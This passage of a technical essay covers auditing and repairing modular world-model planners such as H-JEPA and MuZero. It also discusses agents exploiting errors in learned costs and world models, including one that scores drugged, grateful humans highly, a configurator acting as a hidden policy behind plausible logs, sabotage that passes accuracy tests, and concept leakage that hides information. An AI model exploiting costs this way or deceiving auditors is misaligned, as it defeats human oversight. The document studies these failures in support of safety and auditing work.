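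Such a network could give its best score to a room full of people whom the robot keeps drugged and grateful. Byrnes doesn't claim this must happen. He expects the frozen network to misjudge scenes unlike the ones people rated, the critic to misjudge plans unlike anything in its past, and the agent to find those errors because it searches for low cost. The experiments on adversarial plans have since shown the same mechanism on a small scale, with errors in the world model instead of the cost. They don't show that a more capable agent would end up with dangerous aims, which remains a matter of argument. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes architectural changes that might address his objections.

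### LeCun's answers

LeCun has argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that an agent has only the drives its designers give it. The battery example is a fair reply because it doesn't depend on a wish for power. Still, his position implies that an auditor can check the intrinsic cost terms for any that reward control. That search would find one of his own suggestions, a drive to influence the state of the world, which he includes to motivate agency.

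Hard-wiring the drives prevents them from drifting during training, but it doesn't fix a bad cost term. If the frozen term is a network, freezing it also preserves its blind spots.

Guardrails are LeCun's strongest answer, because they reduce the need for a perfect goal. He treats safety as an engineering problem like that of aviation, where designers add protections and improve them with experience. This is quite convincing for a coffee robot, because engineers can list most of the things that must not happen in a kitchen, collect examples, and measure how often a filter misses them. But Byrnes has in mind an agent that invents new technology, and nobody could list its forbidden states beforehand or collect images of them to train a classifier. An auditor could read every guardrail on such an agent and still not know which dangers were left uncovered.

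## Finding which module failed and repairing it

Suppose the coffee robot spills one cup in ten, and its owner can pay for one repair. A wrong prediction in the log of a spill doesn't prove that a correct one would have prevented the spill. The planner might still have failed to find the good route, or the cost might have scored it badly. To find out, engineers replace a module with a better one and run the same tasks again.

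### Replacing one module at a time

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the tasks. The engineers choose, say, 100 starting positions and goals and record how many the original system solves.
2. Replace one module with a perfect or better one and leave the others alone.
3. Run the same tasks and note which ones changed outcome.
4. Put the original module back and replace the next one.
5. Replace modules in pairs.

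| Module | Replacement | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | The true simulator, which runs every candidate plan | A real kitchen has no exact simulator |
| Planner | An exhaustive search, or a solution that people already know | Ten options for each of 30 movements make 10³⁰ plans |
| Cost | A hand-written distance between true positions | Easy to write for a block on a table, hard for a tidy kitchen |
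| Perception | The true positions of all objects | The world model expects latent states, not positions |

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Besmira Nushi and colleagues developed a method for finding faults in systems made of several trained components. They tested it on a program that writes captions for photographs, having people correct one component's output at a time and measuring how much the final caption improved. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes one of their cases, in which every component contributed to the mistaken caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector reported a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language component then wrote an implausible sentence about it, which the system chose even though it ranked 108th among 500 candidates. In a follow-up, *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), Nushi, Kamar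 and Horvitz argued that a single score doesn't show the conditions under which a system fails, and combined human and machine analysis to describe them.

### When the gains do not add up

Here is a made-up example with two modules and 100 tasks.

| World model | Planner | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 40% |
| Perfect | Original | 55% |
| Original | Better | 45% |
| Perfect | Better | 90% |

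The perfect world model adds 15 points and the better planner adds 5, but together they add 50. The other 30 points come from tasks that need both improvements, such as one with a cup behind the kettle, where the original world model mispredicts the contact and the original search never tries the high route.

The credit each module gets depends on the order of the repairs. A team that repairs the world model first would credit it with 15 points and the planner with 35. A team that repairs the planner first would credit it with 5 points and the world model with 45. Averaging the two orders gives each module's Shapley value, which is 30 for the world model and 20 for the planner. This is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the gain from a single repair, which is 15 points for the world model or 5 for the planner.

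Even the number of tasks that need both repairs is uncertain. It is 30 + d, where d is the number of tasks that either repair alone would fix. The better planner fixes only 5 tasks by itself, so d is between 0 and 5, assuming that neither repair breaks a task that used to work. Comparing the four runs task by task gives the exact number, which is why step 3 records individual outcomes.

Liu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind inside H-JEPA's planner, with the world model frozen. They replaced the search for subgoals, the search for movements, or both with proposals from a network they had trained, and the world model then ranked those proposals.

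| Subgoals from | Movements from | Success on AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original search | Original search | 72.0% |
| Proposals | Original search | 63.3% |
| Original search | Proposals | 84.7% |
| Proposals | Proposals | 86.7% |

Replacing only the subgoal search with proposals lowered the score by 8.7 points. When the movements also came from proposals, the same replacement raised the score by 2 points. An engineer who tested it alone would have discarded it, although the 2-point gain is only three episodes out of 150.

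Small differences like that can easily be noise. When Liu and colleagues ran the original planner three times on the same 50 tasks, it solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and 48% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. In the made-up example, the better planner's 5-point gain would not be meaningful after one run on so few tasks.

The world model is the most opaque module, but it isn't necessarily the cause of most failures. *IMWM* (2026) gave a planner perfect predictions while keeping its search budget and cost function the same. Success barely improved, and it fell on one task. The remaining failures were search failures, in which the planner never tried a plan that worked. The paper limits this conclusion to the budget and cost function it tested, and a larger search might have made better use of the perfect predictions.

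### Labelling a single failure

Success rates don't explain why one particular cup spilled. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, found a way to label failures individually, using tasks for which they already had a working solution. Usually this was a recorded action sequence whose final image served as the goal. They computed the planner's own cost for that solution and compared it with the costs of the candidates the planner had tried:

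search failure if Ĉ(known solution) < min Ĉ(candidates), otherwise scoring failure

If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the planner considered, the planner's search missed it. Otherwise, the planner considered at least one plan that scored as well as or better than the known solution.

| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
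| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (simulated robot arm) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |

A scoring failure can still come from either the cost or the world model, because the cost scores predicted states. To tell which was responsible, Jia and colleagues also applied the cost to the image the simulator produced after each plan. On Metaworld, the cost distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on these images but 0.54, close to guessing, on the predictions. So the cost was sound there, and the scoring errors came from the world model's predictions.

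They also damaged a module on purpose to see whether the labels would change. They stored the numbers in the PushT world model's predictor with fewer bits, which makes its predictions cruder, and changed nothing else. With DINO-WM, the share of failures labelled as scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM tolerated lower precision, but its share was 73% at 4 bits. This is the best evidence that the method can find the faulty module, because they knew where the fault was.

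The labels also indicated whether more search would help. With DINO-WM, a search four times larger raised the number of solved PushT tasks from 62 to 70 out of 96, but the number of solved Metaworld tasks fell from 45 to 43 out of 112.

The label is less useful for choosing a repair. Jia and colleagues tested two repairs, one suited to each kind of failure, and in 188 failures exactly one of them worked. The label pointed to the right repair in 151 of these cases, but shuffled labels would have been right in about 136. Comparing the repairs' overall success rates led to the same choice as the label in every setting they tried. An auditor would still need a known solution for each failure, which for a spill could mean guiding the arm through the task by hand.

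The diagnosis for one system may not apply to another, even on the same task. Tian and colleagues traced many of DINO-WM's failures on Wall to mispredicted movements, while Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures there. The two groups used different problems and different reference plans, which may explain why their findings differ.

### Planners that get stuck

*Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) examined JEPA planners that repeat a failing action. In its main tests, an agent has 30 rounds to push a block to a goal position. In each round, the planner replans by following gradients, starting from the unused remainder of the previous plan (a warm start).

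A failure counted as a stall if the block moved less than 5 pixels and turned less than 5 degrees over rounds 20 to 30. In 12 of the 15 pushing settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls. These settings included block shapes from the training data and undisturbed images, so unfamiliar conditions can't be the whole explanation. In the settings analysed most closely, the world model predicted progress in every round while the block didn't move. The agent usually moved out and back, so the next image looked the same, and the warm-started planner returned almost the same plan.

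To find the fault, Lee and colleagues took the state at round 25 of 101 stalls in which the agent was idle.

1. They listed 51 simple plans, each a straight movement followed by holding still, along with the planner's own plan and eight new searches from random starting points.
2. They computed the cost of every plan twice, using the states the world model predicted and the images the simulator produced.
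3. They compared the simple plans with staying in place.

| Label | Costs from simulated images | Costs from the world model | Module at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective trap | No simple plan is at least 5% cheaper than staying | Not needed for the label | Cost |
| Misranked | A simple plan is cheaper than staying | Staying is cheaper | World model |
| Search failure | A simple plan is cheaper than staying | That plan is also cheaper, but the planner missed it | Planner |

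None of the 101 stalls was a search failure. With the T-shaped block, 45% were objective traps, which leaves about 55% as misranked.

The labels, however, oversimplify the causes. In 97% of the objective traps, the world model also underestimated the cost of staying, so two modules were wrong at once. The traps also depend on the list of plans, which contained only straight movements. A plan that went around the block and pushed it from the other side might have had a lower cost. Lee and colleagues add that the training data rarely include an agent moving and then holding still, which may exaggerate how often the world model undervalued such plans.

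The same tests found other faults elsewhere:

- In a maze, at least 93% of the idle failures were objective traps. The world model's prediction for staying was off by about 1%, but even simple plans that brought the agent closer to the goal didn't lower the cost.
- When Lee and colleagues coloured the block red, the fault was in perception. A probe could still read the block's position, but R² for its angle fell from 0.95 to 0.49, so the cost largely ignored the angle.
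- When they used the cross-entropy method, which samples new plans in every round, the agent no longer sat idle. With T-shaped and I-shaped blocks and on undisturbed PushT images, the block still didn't move in 90% to 99% of the failures.

This diagnosis required a simulator that could return to the exact moment of the stall. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a method that needs only labelled observations. In a simulated car, a probe for obstacles scored an AUROC of 0.85 on states encoded from real observations and 0.71 on states the world model had imagined 15 steps ahead. The paper attributes the drop to the world model's predictions because it used the same probe on both. But a probe trained on observed states may simply work less well on imagined ones, and the result comes from a single training run.

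### Replanning hides bad choices

A robot that replans after every movement can correct many of its mistakes, so its success rate is a poor measure of how well it ranks plans. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured success and ranking separately. In 144 episodes per task, they ran every candidate from the planner's final round in the simulator, both with a small search of 320 plans and with the released setting of 9,000. These are the results for JEPA-WM on PointMaze.

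| Measure | Small search | Released search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with replanning | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Success with a single plan | 61.8% | 77.1% |
| At least one final candidate works | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The top-scored candidate works | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| A random final candidate works | 34.0% | 76.9% |

The robot succeeded about 90% of the time with both the small search and the larger one. With the small search, it had a working plan among its candidates in nine episodes out of ten, but ranked a failing plan first in more than a third of those. With the larger search, the top-scored candidate was no better than a random one, because the search had already gathered mostly similar plans.

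Zhang and Li then computed the planner's distance to the goal from the state each plan really reached. Their ranking error is 0 when the planner always chooses the best plan and 1 when it chooses at random. On PointMaze, this error fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of it came from the world model. On PushT, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so perfect predictions would hardly have helped and the problem was the distance itself.

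Replanning didn't help the stalled agents because each new plan started from the same state. Zhang and Li recommend publishing the single-plan success rate and the ranking quality alongside the usual success rate. A certifier for a robot that handles liquids should require at least the single-plan rate, because replanning can't undo a spill.

### Accurate models that plan badly

Testing the world model's prediction error alone is quicker than replacing modules, but it can mislead. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Developers train the model to predict well, then use it to earn reward, and better predictions don't always lead to more reward.

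Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when accuracy was measured on data covering the full range of states.

They also deliberately made a model worse for planning without reducing its accuracy. They started with a cart-and-pole model whose planner earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only the last layer, about 1% of the model's parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. Someone with access to the weights could therefore sabotage a robot in a way that an auditor's standard accuracy test would miss.

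The strong correlation between prediction error and success in the RoboJEPA experiments is consistent with this. Better prediction usually helps across many ordinarily trained models, but a particular model can be an exception. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, of three versions of LeWorldModel, the least accurate at predicting one step planned best over long distances.

Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to training examples near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, trained the model and the policy together on a single objective, which blurs the boundary between them. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed and classified the proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based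 Reinforcement Learning*. More recently, *ATM* (2026) proposed a different test, which measures how well one can infer the action from two successive latent states. Across three tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than prediction loss did.

### Three kinds of repair

Lee and colleagues tried repairs to the cost, the world model and the planner on the same tasks, so their results can be compared directly. Each figure is the success rate over 150 episodes, and differences of a few percentage points are within the variation between runs.

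| Repair | Module changed | T-shaped block | New square block | PushT | Medium maze | New mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 53% | 23% | 64% | 79% | 57% |
| Equal weight on all predicted states | Cost | 60% | 21% | 67% | 79% | 72% |
| Memory of past errors | World model | 69% | 29% | 77% | 78% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning before use | World model | 68% | 31% | 66% | 73% | 49% |
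| Updating weights during use | World model | 85% | 37% | 84% | 79% | 64% |
| Random restart in every round | Planner | 66% | 35% | 69% | 71% | 62% |

The table compares repair methods, but the pushing tasks and the mazes used different world models, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning a model on blocks would make that model worse in a maze.

### Changing the goal or the cost

The easiest correction is to give the planner another goal. If the coffee robot puts the cup on the wrong tray, its owner can show it a photograph of the right one without retraining any network. A language model can also accept a new instruction, so this is only a small advantage for the modular design.

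Changing how the cost scores plans is more powerful. The planner in Lee and colleagues' experiments puts about half the weight on the last predicted state. Weighting every predicted state equally raised success in new mazes from 57% to 72% but did not help with the square block. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* identifies a related mistake, in which a planner may plan ten steps ahead, carry out three and replan, yet score only the tenth state, which the robot may never reach. Scoring the state where the robot stops to replan repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom. On a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door, planning with the best cost succeeded only 26.5% of the time, while a planner with intermediate waypoints succeeded between 78.8% and 92.7% of the time.

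Ranking plans better doesn't always lead to better behaviour. Zhang and Li trained one new scorer for PointMaze and one for PushT. Both ranked a fixed set of plans better than the original cost did, but neither raised the success rate. A regulator therefore couldn't have taken the improved ranking as proof of repair.

### Correcting the world model

Lee and colleagues' memory leaves the weights alone and records the world model's mistakes. After each movement, it stores the difference between the state that followed and the state the world model had predicted:

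r[t] = s[t+1] − Pred(s[t], a[t])

When the planner considers a similar movement from a similar state, the memory adds the stored errors to the prediction, with a weight w that shrinks as the similarity decreases:

corrected prediction = Pred(s, a) + Σ wᵢ·rᵢ / max(1, Σ wᵢ)

Suppose the world model predicted that a push would move the block 3 cm, and it didn't move. The stored error is −3. If the planner proposes the same push again, w is 1 and the corrected prediction is 0 cm, so the push no longer looks like progress. For a less similar push with w = 0.5, the correction is −1.5 cm. (The real memory does this with latent numbers instead of centimetres.)

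Used alone, the memory raised success on four pushing settings without losing any episode that the original planner had solved. On the medium maze it changed success by at most about 5 points under any of the three dynamics tested, because the world model wasn't causing the failures there. The memory's corrections are also easy to audit, because each one comes from a particular movement in the log. But the memory starts empty in every episode, so the robot has to make a mistake once before it can avoid it. This is acceptable when the mistake is harmless, such as pushing a block that won't move, but the memory is not much use when the first mistake does the damage, such as spilling a cup of coffee.

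AdaJEPA, which updates the world model's weights during use, had the best results on most pushing tasks. It takes one training step after each movement, using the five most recent movements, and restores the original weights at the start of the next episode. This complicates an audit because the world model that made a bad prediction is no longer the one examined before deployment. Investigators would need the weights after each update, or a log complete enough to recompute them.

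Fine-tuning before use avoids that problem because the weights are fixed before anyone approves them. Lee and colleagues let the original planner attempt separate practice episodes, then retrained part of the world model on what happened, including the stalls. They tested it on new shapes and altered images as well as familiar ones. The success rate rose for most shapes but fell in the mazes, from 57% to 49% on new layouts. Results on another set of episodes, set aside for deciding whether to keep the fine-tuning, correctly predicted this drop.

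Combining fine-tuning with the memory succeeded 79% of the time on the T-shaped block and 81% on PushT. On 600 new episodes across four pushing settings, the combination solved 134 that the original planner had failed, but failed 41 that the original had solved. That is a net gain of 15.5 percentage points, but a household robot repaired this way could stop working in situations it used to handle.

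*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change (2025)* notes that fitting a world model closely to the agent's own experience is tolerable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

Developers can also train a new world model. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) added to training a comparison of the outcomes of two different actions from the same starting point. Success rose from 86% to 100% on TwoRoom and also improved on Cube, but the gains on PushT were within the variation between training runs. Retraining also takes auditors more work than any other repair, because they have to train and test every probe again.

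### Changing the planner

When the world model and cost are frozen, the auditor can keep the old probes and goal tests. Random restarts worked well on blocks but lowered success from 79% to 71% on the medium maze and by 13 to 15 points under lower mass or higher damping. Combined with fine-tuning, they turned 161 of the 600 new pushing episodes from failures into successes and 54 from successes into failures.

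Jia and colleagues tried a gentler change. They searched recorded demonstrations for movements with a similar start and end, added 100 of these to the planner's final candidates, and used the unchanged cost to choose among them all. On PushT, the number of solved tasks rose from 62 to 78 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM, and no previously solved task was lost. All 30 newly solved tasks had been search failures. On Metaworld, where the predictions were at fault, adding the recorded movements changed almost nothing.

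One repair for Metaworld bypasses the world model and carries out the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when the world model was used to choose among the same demonstrations. But on Wall it solved 3 of 64, because the demonstrations go through the door at different times and their average runs into the wall. Bypassing the world model also leaves the auditor without predicted states or costs to examine, so the repair gives up the explicit plans that were the main argument for the modular design.

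After finishing development, Liu and colleagues generated 50 new AntMaze tasks, and their proposal network raised success on these from 74.7% with the original search to 92.0%. With the same settings, it also beat the original search on Cube, PushT and a navigation task. On Wall, the round-trip check nearly matched a world model fine-tuned on corrected data.

Repairs to different modules can also overlap. On the T-shaped block, Lee and colleagues' memory added about 15 points and random restarts added about 13, but the two together added only 13. Both break the same loop, the memory by correcting the prediction and the restarts by changing the plan. The separate gains add up to about 28 points, so a team that tested each repair alone would expect too much, and it needs to test the combination it intends to install.

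## Keeping the boundaries between modules intact

If engineers blame the coffee robot's spills on its world model and install a better one, they assume that the old model only made predictions. Training can make that assumption false without changing the system's diagram. The world model may learn only what the planner needs to know about the world, and a compiled policy can take over decisions the planner used to make. Designers know several ways to prevent this, but the most readable designs have so far worked only in small or simplified settings.

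### Models that predict only what the planner needs

Developers usually train a world model to match what actually happened. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued for training it for its use instead. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects rewards (the opposite of costs), and a value function v estimates how much reward will follow from each state. To evaluate a policy, the planner computes

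T[v](s) = average of r + γ · v(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state according to the model, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation always gives the same result with both.

Suppose the coffee robot is about to drop a cup. The immediate reward is −1, γ is 0.9, and the value function gives −5 to any spill, whether the coffee lands on the counter or on a laptop. The reward plus the discounted value is −1 + 0.9 · (−5) = −5.5 in both cases. A model that always predicts a spill on the counter is therefore value equivalent to one that predicts the spill correctly. An auditor who decoded its prediction would read "counter" even when the coffee was about to land on the laptop.

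The mistake doesn't affect the planner until somebody changes the aims. If the engineers decide that a laptop spill is worth −20, the correct result becomes −19, but the world model still predicts a spill on the counter and the planner still gets −5.5. Someone who changed only the cost module would see no effect, because the fault is in the world model.

Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because a small network shouldn't use its capacity to model details that don't affect planning. In their experiments on small grid worlds, a ball-catching game and pole balancing, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to match observed transitions, especially when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the theory further.

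They also proved that the freedom shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow. For example, the transition probabilities of a world with 10 states and 4 actions contain 360 free numbers. Training against m independent policies and k independent value functions leaves at most 10 · (40 − m·k) of these undetermined. With 2 policies and 5 value functions, up to 300 remain, while with 4 policies and 10 value functions none remain and only the true model fits. A developer who wants a world model that auditors can rely on should therefore train it for many different costs, or train it to predict observations as well.

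### What researchers found inside MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without knowing the rules, is the best-known system of this kind. It plans by tree search, exploring possible moves and spending more effort on promising ones. Its developers trained the encoder, the world model, the value function and a policy together to predict rewards, values and the actions the search chose, but not the next board position.

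*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) uses a simple control task to compare the latent states that the encoder computed from real observations with those the model predicted by rolling forward from the first encoded state. The two often diverge, so the earlier caution about probing predicted states applies to MuZero too.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 80 agents on pole balancing, a simulated lunar landing and the Atari game Breakout. The agents' models predicted rewards almost perfectly over a few steps, but their errors grew as they predicted further ahead, even for the agents' own way of playing. The errors were larger for action sequences the agents were unlikely to choose.

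They then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all moves as equally promising, and estimated the value of final positions by random play inside the model. In lunar landing and Breakout, this search failed completely. In pole balancing it worked somewhat, but much worse than the same search did with the true simulator. The policy had been steering the search towards actions on which the model was accurate. An engineer who put a new planner into MuZero could easily blame the planner for failures that came from the model, because the old combination had hidden the model's weakness.

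Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games with a decoder that turns latent states back into boards and screens. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. In Breakout, the ball was missing even when they decoded a real, current screen. An auditor would have to work out whether the latent state had lost the ball, the most important object in the game, or the decoder had failed to draw it.

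The search tree for Gomoku contained impossible positions, such as stones placed on occupied points or moves made after somebody had won. The boards decoded from these states were blurry, but the value estimates stayed accurate up to about 10 moves past the end of the game, so the planner was getting useful values from states that didn't correspond to any real position. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, playing strength fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Longer searches also did worse on the Wall task.

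Adding the decoder changed playing strength only modestly. In Go, the model was rated 1,089 with the decoder and 1,000 without it, and in Breakout it scored 359 with the decoder and 383 without it. But training the decoder also pushes the model to keep visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero is probably harder to interpret than one trained with a decoder.

A jointly trained model can still be readable. *LeWorldModel* trains its encoder and predictor together, but only on prediction, and probes can read positions from it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) adds training objectives that depend on the action. Success on PushT rose from 49% for the original model to 93% for the best variant, while the R² of a linear probe for the state stayed at about 0.9, so the state was no harder to read. Probe accuracy therefore didn't indicate which model would plan well.

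*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that a single probe can't evaluate both a representation trained to forecast and one trained to decide, because the two keep different information. An auditor therefore needs to know which training signals shaped the model before choosing probes.

### When a policy replaces the planner

Besides saving time, the compiled policy in LeCun's design lets the agent do more than one thing at once, because its single world model can plan only one task at a time. If ǎ[t] is the planner's best action in state s[t], training the policy A minimises

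D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where D measures the difference between the two actions. The agent can run several such policies at once, each for its own set of tasks. When a policy is in control, the system still records the cost of the current state and may predict one step ahead, but it never compares alternatives. The log then contains no rejected routes and no reason for the chosen one.

A compiled policy also keeps the aims of the plans it was trained on. In the earlier laptop example, raising the guardrail weight from 1 to 2 made the planner move the cup around the laptop instead of over it. A policy that had copied thousands of the old plans would still carry the cup over the keyboard. To fix this, the engineers would have to rerun the planner under the new cost and retrain the policy, and the correction would be reliable only in situations similar to the retraining examples.

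Copying errors can also accumulate. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a copy errs with probability ε on the states its teacher visits, the extra cost over T steps can grow as T²·ε, because one mistake may lead to states that the teacher never demonstrated. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 units, compared with T·ε = 0.1 if the errors were independent. A standard remedy is to let the copy act, compute what the planner would have done in the states the copy reaches, and retrain the copy on those actions.

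In TD-MPC, a popular family of control methods, the planner and the policy depend on each other. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy suggests candidate actions to the planner, and a critic scores the end of each plan as if the policy acts next. The robot carries out the planner's choice, and the resulting data train the world model, the critic and the policy. A change to the policy therefore changes both the plans the planner considers and their scores.

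In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured what this does to the critic in TD-MPC2, a widely used version. They compared its estimates with the reward the policy earned over 100 episodes. The critic overestimated by 15% for a simulated one-legged hopper, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

They trace the errors to a mismatch between the planner and the policy. Because the planner chooses the actions, the robot seldom visits the states the policy alone would have reached, so the critic's estimates there go uncorrected. Their fix keeps the policy close to the planner's recorded behaviour and takes fewer than ten lines of code. It improved performance, particularly on humanoids. Auditors also have reason to prefer it, because a policy that stays close to the planner better predicts what the planner will do.

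One method, BMPC, copies the planner more directly by rerunning it on stored states and training the policy on the new plans. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that the robot never carries out those plans, so experience may never correct the errors they exploit. An adversarial plan could enter the policy this way and later look like an ordinary reflex, with no predicted states to show where it came from.

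*Dream-MPC* (2026) uses TD-MPC2's critic to estimate the value of behaviour produced by BMPC's stronger policy. When trained without the planner, the critic gave almost the same value to every episode. Training with the planner brought its estimates much closer to the actual values, though they were still too low. A critic's estimates therefore depend on which module chose the actions during training, even after the critic is frozen.

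Operators may also have a reason to switch the planner off. In experiments by He and colleagues, planning clearly beat MuZero's policy alone, but they cite earlier work by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues that found little benefit from planning at test time in most domains. Where the policy does just as well alone, removing the planner saves computation and leaves the success rate unchanged. It would also remove the plan log, and nobody could tell from the usual performance figures.

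### The configurator

The configurator crosses module boundaries by design, since its job is to adjust the other modules. LeCun suggests it could do this by feeding extra inputs to the networks inside perception and the world model. He wants a configurator so that different tasks can reuse the same hardware and share knowledge.

For an auditor, a world model that changes with the configurator's output is many models. A probe that reads the cup's tilt correctly during "carry the cup" might fail during "clear the table", because perception may keep different information for each task. A team can test every setting if the configurator chooses among 20 fixed ones, but not if it outputs a list of 100 continuous numbers. In that case, the best option is to log the numbers and flag any that differ from those in the tests.

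The configurator could also become a hidden policy. If developers train it on task success, it might learn to adjust the world model so that every route except the one that worked in training appears to end in a spill. The planner would then choose that route, and the log would appear to show a good reason for the choice, although the configurator had made the decision. To detect this, engineers could run some of the rejected routes in a simulator and check whether the predicted spills happen.

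None of the released planners discussed so far has a configurator. The nearest equivalent is the upper level of H-JEPA, which only sets subgoals. LeCun's advice to let the configurator change only the weights of the intrinsic cost terms would make the system's aims easier to follow, but it doesn't cover how the configurator adjusts perception or the world model.

### Changing anything changes everything

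Modules can depend on each other even when developers train them separately. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model combines many input signals, changing one alters the best weights for all the others. The same applies to settings, thresholds and the selection of training data.

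Suppose engineers retrain the coffee robot's encoder so that it recognises glass cups. As the LeWorldModel example showed, training may not favour any particular rotation of the latent space, so the new encoder can store the cup's height in a different mixture of numbers. The predictor, the critic, the guardrail detectors, the compiled policy and the auditor's probes all learned the old mixture, so they may misread the new one. Starting from the old weights reduces the shift, but the errors caused by a small shift are harder to notice than a complete failure.

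Sculley and colleagues also warn about correction cascades. A team that needs a slightly different model often trains a small correction on top of an existing one. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the correction still compensates for the old errors. The adapter that Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained to repair a latent distance has this weakness, since it fits one encoder. The memory of past errors that Lee and colleagues tested largely avoids the problem by starting empty in every episode.

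They also warn about undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. If a cleaning schedule relies on the critic's estimate of spills, replacing the critic could change when the floor gets washed, and nobody auditing the robot would know to check the schedule.

### Tests of the boundaries

The easiest test is to read the training code and list which errors adjust which weights. In TD-MPC2, for example, a single combined loss trains the encoder, the world model, the reward predictor and the critic, so an auditor can tell that errors in the value estimates help shape the latent state. Reading the code shows which influences are possible, but not how strong they are.

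Engineers can test how strong the boundaries between modules are by freezing one module and retraining another. Suppose a robot succeeds on 80% of tasks. The engineers freeze its world model and train a new critic for a different goal. The robot then succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 81% when they retrain everything. The frozen model evidently holds knowledge that is useful for the new goal. A result of 35% would suggest that the model had specialised in the old goal. The free-search experiment on MuZero was a related test, and the new planner failed with the old model.

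An auditor can measure what bypasses the interface with two extra networks. One tries to predict the planner's choice of route from the quantities on the auditor's list, such as tilt, height and the kettle's position, and the other from the full latent state. If the first is right 70% of the time and the second 95%, about a quarter of the choices seem to depend on something that isn't on the list. That could be a harmless detail, such as which side of the tray is free, but it shows the auditor where to look next. A simpler check is to change only the goal, keeping the state, action and configuration the same. The predicted next state should not change.

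Engineers can also run the compiled policy and the planner on the same states and count disagreements. If they find none in 300 randomly chosen states, they can be about 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 1% (3/300). The states should come from episodes that the policy controlled, because it may reach situations that the planner would have avoided. As with safety filters, engineers should count separately for each kind of hazard. Agreement is weak evidence when the policy supplies the planner's starting candidates, so some searches should start from random candidates.

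### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Designers can also make the interface readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained networks to first predict a list of concepts that people had named and labelled, then make the final decision from that list alone. In the coffee robot, perception would send the planner only a list such as "tilt 4 degrees, cup 80% full, kettle 12 cm to the left". A person who noticed a wrong entry could correct it and see the decision change.

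Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. On the X-rays, these models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On the birds, the error rate was about 18% for ordinary models and 24% for bottleneck models when they trained the concept stage first and the decision stage afterwards. Training both stages together reduced the bottleneck models' error rate to about 20%, but it lets the decision stage influence what the concept outputs mean.

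Researchers soon found that the concept outputs carried more information than their names suggested, a problem they call leakage. If the "tilted" output is a probability, a person would read both 0.51 and 0.52 as unsure, but the network could learn to use the difference to signal whether there is a laptop nearby. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that such outputs can help predict a label even when the named concepts are irrelevant to it. Training the stages one after the other does not prevent this, because the decision stage can still use any extra information in the probabilities.

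Forcing every concept to be a plain yes or no closes most of this channel, but accuracy suffers if the list of concepts leaves out something important. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marton Havasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed adding a side channel for the missing information. This recovers accuracy and at least puts the unnamed information in a known place, so an auditor can switch the side channel off and count how many decisions change.

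### World models written as programs

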